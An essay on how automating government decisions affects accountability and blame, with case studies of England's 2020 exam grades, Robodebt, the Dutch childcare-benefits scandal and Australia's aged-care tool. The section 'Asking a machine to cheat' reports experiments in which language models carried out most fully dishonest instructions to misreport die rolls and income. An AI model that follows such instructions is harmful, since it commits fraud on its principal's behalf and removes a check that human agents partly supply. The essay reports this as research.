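Software cannot take a bribe, which is a serious argument for using it to award contracts, but the people who write its criteria and control its data can be bribed. A year after Diella's appointment as a virtual minister, investigators were looking into an alleged bid-rigging scheme at the agency that developed it, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). If they prove the allegations, people and perhaps companies will face the penalties, as they would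 have without a virtual minister.

In November 2026 Diella still had the title. The news site 24 Orë reported that Diella had presented, by video, a new system of centralised procurement (*Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*), and that Rama had announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni (*Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). In an undated announcement by the government's press office, the Media and Information Agency (*Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*), the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, described AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year. Diella therefore seems to have received the title well before it could do the job.

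### Correcting or replacing the program

Selection can still work on a program, and in some ways it works better than with staff, because a department can test a program more thoroughly than a new recruit. Before switching to a new version, the department can run last year's claims through the old and new versions and examine every case where the results differ.

Software can also be more consistent than officials, because designers can build it to produce the same result from the same facts every time. Santow and Sacher, who opposed much of the Australian bill, accept that humans do not always make better decisions than machines and that a calculator beats longhand. Schmitz and Bryson think that well-designed AI could make a bureaucracy more transparent, and even more legitimate, because, like earlier computer systems, it can record how officials reached a decision. If the rule is wrong,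 the program gets every similar case wrong, although a consistent error is easier to correct once someone has found it.

Voters can replace a politician, as in the model by Kartik and colleagues, but only an official or minister can replace a program. That person may have approved the program, in which case replacing it means admitting a mistake. In Australia's job-seeker system, the software was not corrected promptly even after the law changed. Selection therefore depends on someone who has the power to change the program and something to lose by leaving it alone.

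The table rates how much pressure elections, public exposure and career risk can still put on the people involved, compared with a system in which officials decide cases themselves. "Absent" means that the pressure has nothing to act on. The ratings are judgements based on the reasoning above, not measurements.

| | Elections | Public exposure | Career risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | **Absent:** it holds no seat | **Absent:** bad publicity changes nothing until a person edits the program | **Absent:** it has no pay or post |
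| Front-line operator | **Weakened:** pressure from the minister may arrive, but the operator can change little | **Weakened:** the operator can truthfully say that the program decided | **Weakened:** a manager can judge data entry and speed, but not a decision the operator didn't make |
| Senior official | **Intact:** indirect as before, through the minister | **Weakened:** the official can share the blame with the supplier | **Weakened:** the employer can still penalise the official, who may have moved on before the fault appears |
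| Minister | **Weakened:** voters can still remove the minister, but fewer insiders can tell them about a fault | **Intact:** one error repeated thousands of times can make a bigger story than a clerk's slip | **Intact:** a prime minister can still dismiss the minister |
| Supplier | **Absent:** voters cannot remove a company | **Weakened:** other buyers may notice, but the department's name is on the letter | **Weakened:** the company can lose the contract, but only if the department acts |

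Pressure survives best among people at the top, who rarely see a claim, while the operators who see claims every day have the least power to change the result. A minister or senior official who wants to use what pressure remains will need a reliable way to hear from operators and claimants. Good law can improve some of the ratings. For example, the Australian Act makes it harder for the chief executive to blame a supplier.

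### Whether anyone is left to blame

Some philosophers think that stronger pressure would not fully solve the problem, because sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience may act on rules that nobody wrote or could have foreseen, and it would then be unfair to blame its maker or operator for the result. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

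In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher distinguishes liability to compensate for harm from deserving punishment. A legislature can make a company compensate victims even if the company was not at fault, but many people also want to see a wrongdoer punished. A robot is not a fit target for punishment, and its makers may lack the intention or knowledge that would make punishing them just. Danaher worries that the unmet demand for punishment could lead people to blame scapegoats or could damage respect for the law.

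Schmitz and Bryson take the opposite view for public administration. They argue that "ethics sinks", structures in which responsibility disappears between people and AI systems, always result from choices about the technology and the institution around it. They consider an institution negligent if its design allows such a sink. To avoid one, the institution should keep clear and just lines of human accountability, make sure that staff can verify that the system works correctly, and use AI only where it does not damage the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its long-term care for public institutions.

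The holiday-pay error leaves no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes, because whoever wrote the rule could have read it and predicted the refusals. Matthias's argument fits better when a learned model refuses a claim because of a pattern in the data that nobody anticipated. Even then, someone chose to use an unpredictable system to make decisions about people's incomes, and the requirement that staff be able to verify the system would rule out many such choices. Matthias could reply that this person is to blame for taking a risk, but not for the particular refusal.

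That reply seems fair as a point about blame. But holding officials responsible for the risk may be enough to make them careful, because they decide whether to accept that risk when they approve a system. Danaher's warning about scapegoats also matters in practice, since penalising someone who could not have prevented the harm gives nobody a useful reason to take more care.

For government decisions, the design view is more convincing, because a department can usually keep a human decision-maker or a simpler program. But this shows only that an institution can keep someone answerable, and officials who benefit from a sink may prefer to leave it in place.

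### Officials who could refuse

Human staff also restrain government because they can refuse instructions, a check that has little to do with penalties. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that public servants with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another. Some question their instructions, and a few blow the whistle. Better information processing cannot replace this contribution and may threaten it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares AI systems to Zacka's "indifferent" type of official. Schmitz and Bryson think even this comparison may be optimistic, since a system could favour the interests of the company that provides it.

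Bullock, Hammond and Krier, in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), consider how more capable AI would affect the balance between a state's power and its citizens' freedom. They fear that the state might become able to watch and control everyone, for example by automating discretionary decisions inside agencies. They also fear that private groups with powerful AI might leave the state too weak to govern. Refusing to automate is therefore dangerous too, and they recommend institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight.

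*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that states have served their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. An unpopular policy can fail if enough officials or police officers won't carry it out. As AI takes over this work, the paper argues, the state needs less cooperation from citizens, who lose influence even if nobody planned to take it from them. Elections might continue, but citizens would have less leverage to back up their votes.

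These arguments concern institutions and future technology, and they do not measure how often officials' refusals have stopped a bad policy. For ordinary benefit claims, refusal probably takes milder forms, such as a clerk reading an ambiguous payslip generously or sending an odd instruction back for clarification. The same freedom also lets officials delay a lawful reform that voters chose, or treat claimants they dislike harshly. Schmitz and Bryson accept a trade-off between carrying out the legislature's wishes quickly and keeping a civil service that can resist extreme policies. They would protect that resistance by preserving staff autonomy and diversity, and by employing enough people to cope with crises and turnover. A department that did this would give up some of the savings that make automation attractive.

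## Whether people blame officials less when a machine got it wrong

Ethicists and lawyers often warn that software shields officials from blame. An official who followed the program can point to its advice when the decision goes wrong, while one who overruled it has to explain why. The legal scholar Harry Surden imagines that a judge frees a defendant despite a high risk score and the defendant commits another crime. Following the score would have been safer for the judge. In the simple model of an official's choice, this protection lowers *a*, the official's share of the blame.

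This warning includes one claim about the public and another about officials. Even if the public blames officials no less when a machine was involved, officials may act as if it blames them less. Researchers have tested the two claims separately.

### A judge, a drunk driver and an algorithm

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) presented representative samples of Americans with a case much like Surden's. A judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decides alone. In the others, the judge gets advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both, and either follows a recommendation of probation or rejects a recommendation of prison. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

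The first two samples had 923 and 1,842 people. Participants put about 9% more blame on a judge who had followed the algorithm, and about 6% more on one who had overruled it, than on a judge who had decided alone. These are percentages of the whole scale, so even the larger effect is only about 0.8 of a point. The difference between following and overruling was not statistically significant, and a probation officer's advice had a similar effect to the algorithm's. None of this changed how likely participants were to vote for the judge.

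Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. This finding doesn't fit the simple model, in which people divide up a fixed amount of blame.

A third sample, of 1,423 people, showed no significant average difference in blame between a judge with the algorithm and a judge without it. Participants who most trusted experts blamed a judge who overruled the algorithm about a third more than those who trusted experts least. Only a minority trusted experts enough to blame that judge more than one who had decided alone. When the judge followed the algorithm, some participants felt that the judge had handed over a decision that was the judge's to make. That feeling accounted for about two-thirds of the small rise in blame, although Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis is not very robust.

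The experiment covers only mistaken leniency. The researchers could not test a judge who followed bad advice to be harsh, because nobody can know whether a person who was jailed would have offended if released. A wrongly refused benefit claim resembles that untested case more closely, because the harm falls on the person the decision is about and there is no pedestrian's death to report. The judge was also a single person with full power to decide, whereas a benefits operator may have no power to override the system.

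### Evidence that machines do bring leniency

Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, got a different result in China. They gave 1,098 citizens short descriptions of administrative errors. Participants blamed the authorities less when AI had made or helped make the decision than when officials had decided alone. They blamed the authorities more when they learned how deserving the victim was. This second result matters for benefit claims because the public often has firm views about which claimants deserve help.

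The gap in the Chinese result may have arisen because participants expected more of officials than of a new technology, or because they thought nobody in the office could have foreseen the error. Reluctance to criticise the government in a survey can't explain the gap by itself, because it would lower blame for human errors as well.

Some evidence also comes from a laboratory experiment with real money. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl had 149 people at a German university solve logic puzzles. Each then chose whether another participant's pay would depend on the chooser's own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was another person for some and, for others, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's earnings by up to €4.

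In the group with the algorithm, people who had relied on their own answers received an average of €0.85 after a failure, and those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. In the group with a human delegate, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a gap that could easily be chance. So delegating softened the response to failure when the delegate was a machine, but not clearly when it was a person. This evidence is thin, because the first gap was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041), and finding one significant gap and one insignificant gap is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them.

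In a more recent experiment, people felt less outrage when an AI system turned down minority loan applicants than when a person did (Dolan 2026, *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*). Explaining how the algorithm had learned its bias from historical data made them even more forgiving. This counts against the hope that transparency will increase pressure. A good explanation helps an auditor find the fault, but it may also make the organisation seem less responsible for it.

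### When the software comes from outside

Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, 2025) asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by a public body. Respondents held the organisation no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had, but they held it more responsible for an algorithm developed in-house than for one developed externally.

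This fits older research on contracting out. In 2016 James and colleagues reported an experiment in England on whether people blame politicians less for a failing service when someone else runs it. They did not find that hiring a private firm reduced blame. *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (2025) repeated the test with 3,600 participants in a Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea, and found that hiring a private firm did reduce blame, though the effects were typically weaker in East Asia.

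When a department buys its software, some of the blame may therefore shift to the supplier, even if using a machine would not by itself reduce the department's blame. Some of that shift is fair, because the supplier may have built a faulty product. But the department, unlike a claimant, chose the supplier, wrote the contract and could have tested the program.

Participants in these experiments knew from the start who had supplied the service, but a real claimant may never hear of the contractor. Outsourcing probably shields the minister from blame later, when a journalist asks questions and the minister mentions the contractor.

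### Blame that lands on someone else

Even if people blame a department as much as before, they may also blame someone who could not have prevented the harm. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that processed loans and made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting applicants from a protected group. The story did not show which member was at fault. Participants held a human employee more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale.

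The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. Participants saw the AI system as less autonomous, which seemed to explain the effect. If only one member of the team could have chosen otherwise, that member looks responsible. The experiments were not preregistered and concerned a private bank, but the reasoning applies easily to a benefits office.

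The extra blame could make operators more careful if they have real power to override the machine. It would only worry an Australian aged-care assessor who is not allowed to change a funding level. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

People can also blame the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping call that used a cloned voice. The participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that ran the system, the person who used it and the system itself. About a third put some on the AI system. The researchers then explained that a system cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again.

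Participants often shifted at least some of the system's share of the blame to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the company. Estimates of how often range from 27% to 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the definition. Victims in these stories had usually contributed to what happened, for example by failing to check the call. Claimants often contribute too, by leaving a box empty or misreading a question, so if a department says "the system is not responsible", some people might then blame the claimant.

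Some people would rather punish the machine itself. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which more than 6,000 participants could give up their own money to retaliate against unfair treatment. They did so just as often against algorithms as against people. Danaher worries about this demand for punishment, and punishing a program does not make officials more careful.

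### Why the findings differ

The experiments measured different things. The table compares five of them on the points that probably matter most.

| Study | Setting | What the machine did | What participants judged | Compared with no machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues | American court | Advised a judge | Blame on the judge | Slightly more, or no clear difference |
| Tao and colleagues | Chinese administration | Decided, or helped to decide | Blame on the authorities | Less |
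| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Dutch public services | Discriminated | Responsibility of the public body | No less |
| Feier and colleagues | German laboratory | Did a task on someone's behalf | Pay of the person who delegated | Milder after failure |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Private bank | Worked beside an employee | Responsibility of the employee | More |

The findings may differ partly because there is still a human to blame when AI only advises, but not when the decision is fully automated. Both studies that found extra blame left a person in the decision. However, the Chinese participants also blamed the authorities less when AI had only assisted. The studies also differed in country, type of error and wording, so it is impossible to tell which of these differences affected the results.

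People's judgements also depend on the comparison they have in mind. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents who first thought about AI became more critical of human decision-makers. Those who first considered that human recruiters might discriminate became less worried about discrimination by AI. A program's error could therefore look better or worse depending on whether a news story mentions the clerks the program replaced.

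The real-money experiment suggests that punishment may follow a different pattern from stated blame, but it involved small sums, students and no government. People give up nothing when they answer a survey, and the American judge would have kept the same votes whatever they said about blame.

On this evidence, using a machine does not reliably protect an official from blame. The American and Dutch studies come closest to the decisions a democratic government makes, and neither found that using a machine reduced blame. The evidence is stronger that officials are blamed less when an outside supplier is involved. Researchers would learn more from a test of bought-in software that refuses benefit claims, with participants who could withdraw a vote or a payment, than from another vignette about a judge.

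These studies also leave out the steps where automation probably does the most damage to accountability, which are discovering that a decision was wrong and finding out who made it. Participants learn both from the first paragraph of the vignette, but a real claimant may never learn either. In the model's terms, a vignette fixes *k*, the chance of exposure, at 1, so the studies measure only the blame that follows exposure. Even if people fully blamed a department for every error they knew about, most errors could stay hidden.

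People may also blame the government but do nothing about it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave British participants descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. Descriptions that stressed people's inability to understand, reverse or challenge the AI's role sharply reduced both. Someone who feels a complaint can't change anything has less reason to make one, though the study did not measure complaints.

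### What bail judges did in Kentucky

Some of the best evidence on officials themselves comes from Kentucky, where judges set bail by telephone within a day of an arrest. A court officer described the case and could mention whether a points-based tool rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not demand money for release from defendants at low or moderate risk. The tool calculated the scores as before, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk".

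*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used about 131,000 cases to separate the effect of an algorithmic recommendation from that of the risk score. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share of high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation.

A stricter comparison uses only defendants close to the line between moderate risk, which included scores of 13, and high risk, which included scores of 14. Before the law, defendants just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, partly because the judge heard a different label. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is a first estimate of the recommendation's effect. But the law also made discussing the risk level compulsory, and judges had used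 it in only about 80% of cases before. After allowing for that, Albright puts the effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the line who got lenient bail.

To explain why judges would respond to a recommendation that told them nothing new, the paper sets out a small model. A judge pays a price in reputation if a defendant they released commits a crime, and some price for keeping a person in jail. Write P(*m*) for the chance of misconduct after lenient bail and P(*d*) for the chance that a demand for money keeps the defendant in jail, with *c*(*m*) and *c*(*d*) as the costs to the judge. The judge demands money when:

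P(*m*) × *c*(*m*) > P(*d*) × *c*(*d*)

Suppose a defendant released without money bail has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the resulting scandal would be a loss of 100 to the judge. Demanding money bail has a 50% chance of leading to jail, which would be a loss of 30 to the judge. The expected loss is 20 from release without bail and 15 from money bail, so the judge demands money. If the judge can say "I followed the recommendation" and the loss from a scandal drops to 70, the expected loss from release without bail drops to 14, and the judge chooses that instead. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how being able to point to a recommendation could change a decision without changing anyone's view of the risk.

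The most persuasive evidence comes from defendants with a minor charge and no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the label gave judges almost no new information. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, so it is hard to argue that the judges were only learning from the tool.

This doesn't prove that judges were using the recommendation to avoid blame, because Albright inferred the role of blame from the pattern of decisions and did not measure what judges feared. They may have agreed with the legislature, felt bound to respect its wishes, or found it easier to accept the recommendation than to give a reason for rejecting it. The recommendation also carried the authority of a statute. The legislature had set the line so that 90% of cases fell under it, at a time when judges were lenient in only 32%. Following the law is a better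 excuse than following a computer, which may be why judges seem to have felt protected even though the American public did not blame a judge less for using an algorithm.

Anecdotal evidence supports officials' fear of overruling an algorithm. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail went on to kill, and critics pointed out that the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

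Shielding officials from blame can make their decisions better or worse, depending on what the program recommends. The public can see when a judge frees someone who reoffends, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, so fear of blame pushes judges towards jail. The Kentucky recommendation pushed them towards release. A benefits officer who fears a headline about fraud may likewise refuse too many honest claimants, and a program that recommended payment could make that officer fairer. A program that recommended refusal would also shield the officer from blame, but for a harsh decision.

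### Asking a machine to cheat

Software may also change how officials judge themselves. The simple model left out conscience, which restrains people even when nobody will find out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether conscience still restrains people when a machine carries out the act.

Participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned more for reporting higher numbers, up to six cents a roll. When they made the reports themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them. Honesty fell to about 75% when they wrote a rule for each number, about 50% when they picked example data to train the machine, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results.

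The last figure may overstate dishonesty, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose carelessly would also have looked dishonest. But the pattern held when the size of the reported rolls was analysed instead. It also makes sense, because a person who writes "report six whenever I roll a one" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine.

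A government department faces a similar choice. If an official writes a rule that counts holiday pay as wages, the error is written down and a colleague may object. An official who instead tells a machine-learning model to reduce spending on claims may get the same refusals without having asked for them. The experiment suggests that vague goals are more dangerous than explicit rules, but its participants weren't officials and stood to gain only a few cents for themselves, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens in government.

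Köbis and colleagues also found that, with ordinary written instructions, participants were not clearly more likely to ask machines to cheat in the die game than to ask other people. In a second task, declaring income for tax, the difference was small. People and machines differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die game.

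This gives a rough measure of the restraint that Zacka and others attribute to officials who can refuse. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may behave differently. A blunt ban on that particular form of cheating, added to the end of the user's instruction, reduced obedience the most. A general reminder about fairness had much less effect on most of the models, so a department relying on a supplier's broad ethical policy would probably not get the same protection.

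### Acting on a false belief about blame

An official decides whether to check a file before anyone has assigned blame, so the decision depends on the blame they expect. The clerk in the simple model expected to lose 20 from blame, which justified a check because checking would lose them only 10. If that clerk wrongly believes the public will put 60% of the blame on the software, the expected loss falls to 8 and the clerk skips the check. When the public later blames the clerk in full, it is too late to help that claimant.

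Officials would correct the belief only slowly through experience. If only one fault in five is exposed, each month without exposure makes skipping the check seem safe. They might learn faster from a colleague's disgrace, if they can see why it happened.

Officials can also overestimate the danger of overruling a program. A clerk who thinks that any override will end their career will follow the recommendation even when the payslip shows that it is wrong. Most participants in the American experiments did not punish a judge more for overruling the algorithm than for following it, but that does little to reassure a clerk whose manager counts overrides.

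People can also fail to see that delegating to a machine would reduce the blame they face. In the German laboratory, 56% of those who could delegate to an algorithm did so, against 46% of those who could delegate to a person. That difference could easily be chance, and people's doubts about their own answers best predicted whether they delegated. Feier and colleagues found this reassuring, but noted that others might exploit the leniency once it became widely known.

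These studies did not measure how much blame officials expected for following or overruling a program. A department could cheaply survey its staff about this before introducing a program. If staff expect less blame than the public will give them, the department can correct the belief by telling them in advance who will have to answer for an error. If some of the blame does shift to a supplier, telling staff so would weaken the pressure on them, and the department would have to change the arrangement instead.

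## How long public pressure took to stop or change four government systems

Public pressure can take from days to years to stop a faulty system. England's government dropped its 2020 exam grades four days after issuing them. Australia's government kept raising false welfare debts for almost three years after newspapers began reporting them. The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal took about as long, and pressure on Australia's aged-care assessment tool has so far led to only small changes.

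All four became national scandals, which is why so much is known about them. Systems whose faults never became public can't appear on a list like this, so these four cases probably make public pressure look more effective than it usually is.

### England's exam grades

In 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to propose a grade for each pupil and to rank the pupils in each subject. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, had told Ofqual to keep national results close to those of earlier years, but the teachers' proposed grades were much higher, so Ofqual used a statistical model. For most classes, the model used mainly the school's recent results to estimate how many pupils would have earned each grade, then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

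If a school entered 20 pupils for a subject and its past results implied two A grades, the top two pupils got As and the third got a B at best, even if the teachers had proposed five As. Very small classes kept the teachers' grades because there was too little data to adjust them. Private schools had more of these classes, so they gained most from the exception.

The House of Commons Education Committee warned on 11 July, in *Getting the grades they've earned*, that Ofqual's grading method might be unfair to disadvantaged pupils, and asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately. Ofqual did not publish it until 13 August, the day of the A-level results. Pupils learned that morning that the model had lowered about 39% of the grades their teachers had proposed, or about 280,000. Some pupils lost university places within hours.

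Scottish ministers had abandoned a similar system two days earlier. Pupils in England protested outside the education department, lawyers prepared challenges and members of the governing party complained. On 17 August Williamson and Ofqual backed down and awarded the teachers' grades, except where the model's grade was higher.

Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned eight days later. The next day, the government removed Jonathan Slater, the most senior official in the education department. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the model had done roughly what his government had asked for. Williamson kept his post for another 13 months.

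The reversal was also hard on pupils from other years who were competing for the same places and jobs, because the share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. The protests showed that many people were angry, but not which of the lowered grades were wrong.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then claim benefits for six months without working. The software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported earning nothing, and so find an overpayment. The Department of Human Services demanded the money back unless the person could disprove the overpayment, often with payslips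 from years before.

Government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the cabinet approved the scheme, that relying on averaging alone would not comply with the law. After the department automated the checks in 2016, it went from starting about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. By Christmas, the newspapers were full of reports of false debts. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, and the department did not appeal, although an appeal could have led to a public judgment. A Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the department suspend the scheme, but the government kept it running.

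The Commonwealth Ombudsman had also opened an inquiry. Its April 2017 report criticised the scheme's letters and poor support for claimants but did not call the scheme unlawful, and ministers later cited it in their defence. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission, in *Operation Myrtleford*, found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry. It also found that Mark Withnell, from Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for a cabinet committee. An ombudsman who relies mostly on persuasion depends on departments telling the truth. The scheme ran for another two and a half years after the report, and we can't know whether honest answers would have ended it in 2017.

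A second court case finally ended the scheme. Madeleine Masterton had sued first, but the department wiped her debt, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato then sued. On 19 November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone, and eight days later it conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt was unlawful. The scheme had raised such debts against more than 430,000 people. The government later repaid them and settled a class action.

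The government that ran Robodebt won an election in May 2019, while the scheme was still operating. It lost the next one, in May 2022, and within three months the new Labor government had set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. There is little sign that Robodebt decided either election, but the change of government mattered because ministers who had not run the scheme could order an investigation of it.

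The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption commission questioned more than 40 witnesses and found serious corrupt conduct by Wilson and Withnell, but no corrupt conduct by the other four. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution because the law bars prosecutors from using key admissions made during the investigation, and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had left.

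Wilson faced a formal finding nine years after misleading the Ombudsman, and Withnell 11 years after misleading his colleagues. A consequence so distant and uncertain adds little pressure on an official deciding whether to report a legal problem. Claimants were harmed much sooner. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

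### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority helps parents pay for childcare, but parents have to cover part of the bill themselves. For years the authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove paying the last €200 of their own share might have to repay the full €10,000. The authority also treated many of these parents as fraudsters and refused them an affordable payment plan.

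Software played a narrower part here than in the other cases. From 2013 a model trained on past cases gave applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then decided what the parents owed, so many of the worst decisions were not automated in the sense used here.

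In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised in a memo that it had wronged about 300 families and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. The national ombudsman publicly criticised the treatment of the same families in August 2017. Members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept demanding documents, as did journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. Some parents obtained their own files, but officials had blacked out page after page.

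The courts made it harder to hold the authority to account. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so a family that sued before then would probably have lost. The court later admitted that it had kept to this reading for too long. The first count of affected parents was about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

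Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible, resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party on 14 January 2021, and the whole cabinet resigned the next day.

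Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election with one more seat than before, and he formed another government with the same partners. An election was due that March anyway, so ministers lost very little time in office by resigning. Voters were also thinking about the pandemic, and each had only one vote to cover every issue. Palmen's career took an unusual turn in 2024, when she became the junior minister responsible for compensating the families.

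### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Assessors using Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool have been unable to override its results for ongoing home support since November 2025. The government made this decision in its 2024–25 budget, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, and officials later admitted there had been no consultation on the final algorithm. Earlier guidance had promised assessors an override, as Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*.

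The department anticipated the main objection. *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, includes the department's question-and-answer sheet for the launch. One question was how anyone would know the result was right once assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement to change it. The suggested answer was that the algorithm was based on data from 22,000 assessments and that the department would monitor it.

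Those assessments came from a 2023 trial that collected data to build the classification system. The consultants who reviewed the data found that assessors had rarely used the cognition tests during the first half of the trial. They also thought it wise to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding.

Complaints rose quickly after the launch. The department received 414 requests for review by 23 January 2026 and resolved two of them in that time, as The Mallee (2026) reported. The total later reached 989, against 170 in the whole of the previous financial year, according to Liao. Since the 989 arrived in about seven months, the monthly rate was roughly ten times higher. By early June the department had finalised 606 requests:

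| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Reviewer upheld the decision | 92 |
| Reviewer varied it or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they either upheld or changed. People who are content with their level don't ask for a review, so this figure can't be read as the tool's error rate. The figures also don't separate changes that corrected an assessor's answers from changes that rejected the tool's result. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If it kept up that pace, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review, and nobody knows how many of the others had a good case.

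For some of these people, a correction comes too late. John Wilson died in April 2026, three weeks before the funding came through, SBS News reported. The algorithm may not explain every such delay. About 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, just before the override ended, and the average wait was 53.5 days, according to ANAO. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits, higher prices and co-payments among the things speeding up older people's decline.

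In February, independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were just "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Other independents and small parties then wrote to him (*Crossbench to Rae*, 2026). In April, the Ombudsman announced an investigation, which the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

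The patient group MND Australia responded in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints alone could miss the real problem, the algorithm. Motor neurone disease can disable a person within months, and the algorithm had repeatedly failed to treat such cases as urgent. Scarr described one of these cases in a *Senate Speech*. On 3 June the government announced a faster route for people with the disease.

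The government also ordered a three-month review but left human oversight out of it, according to *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026). From 29 June, an assessment with a clear input error could go back to the assessor, who could correct the answers but still not the result.

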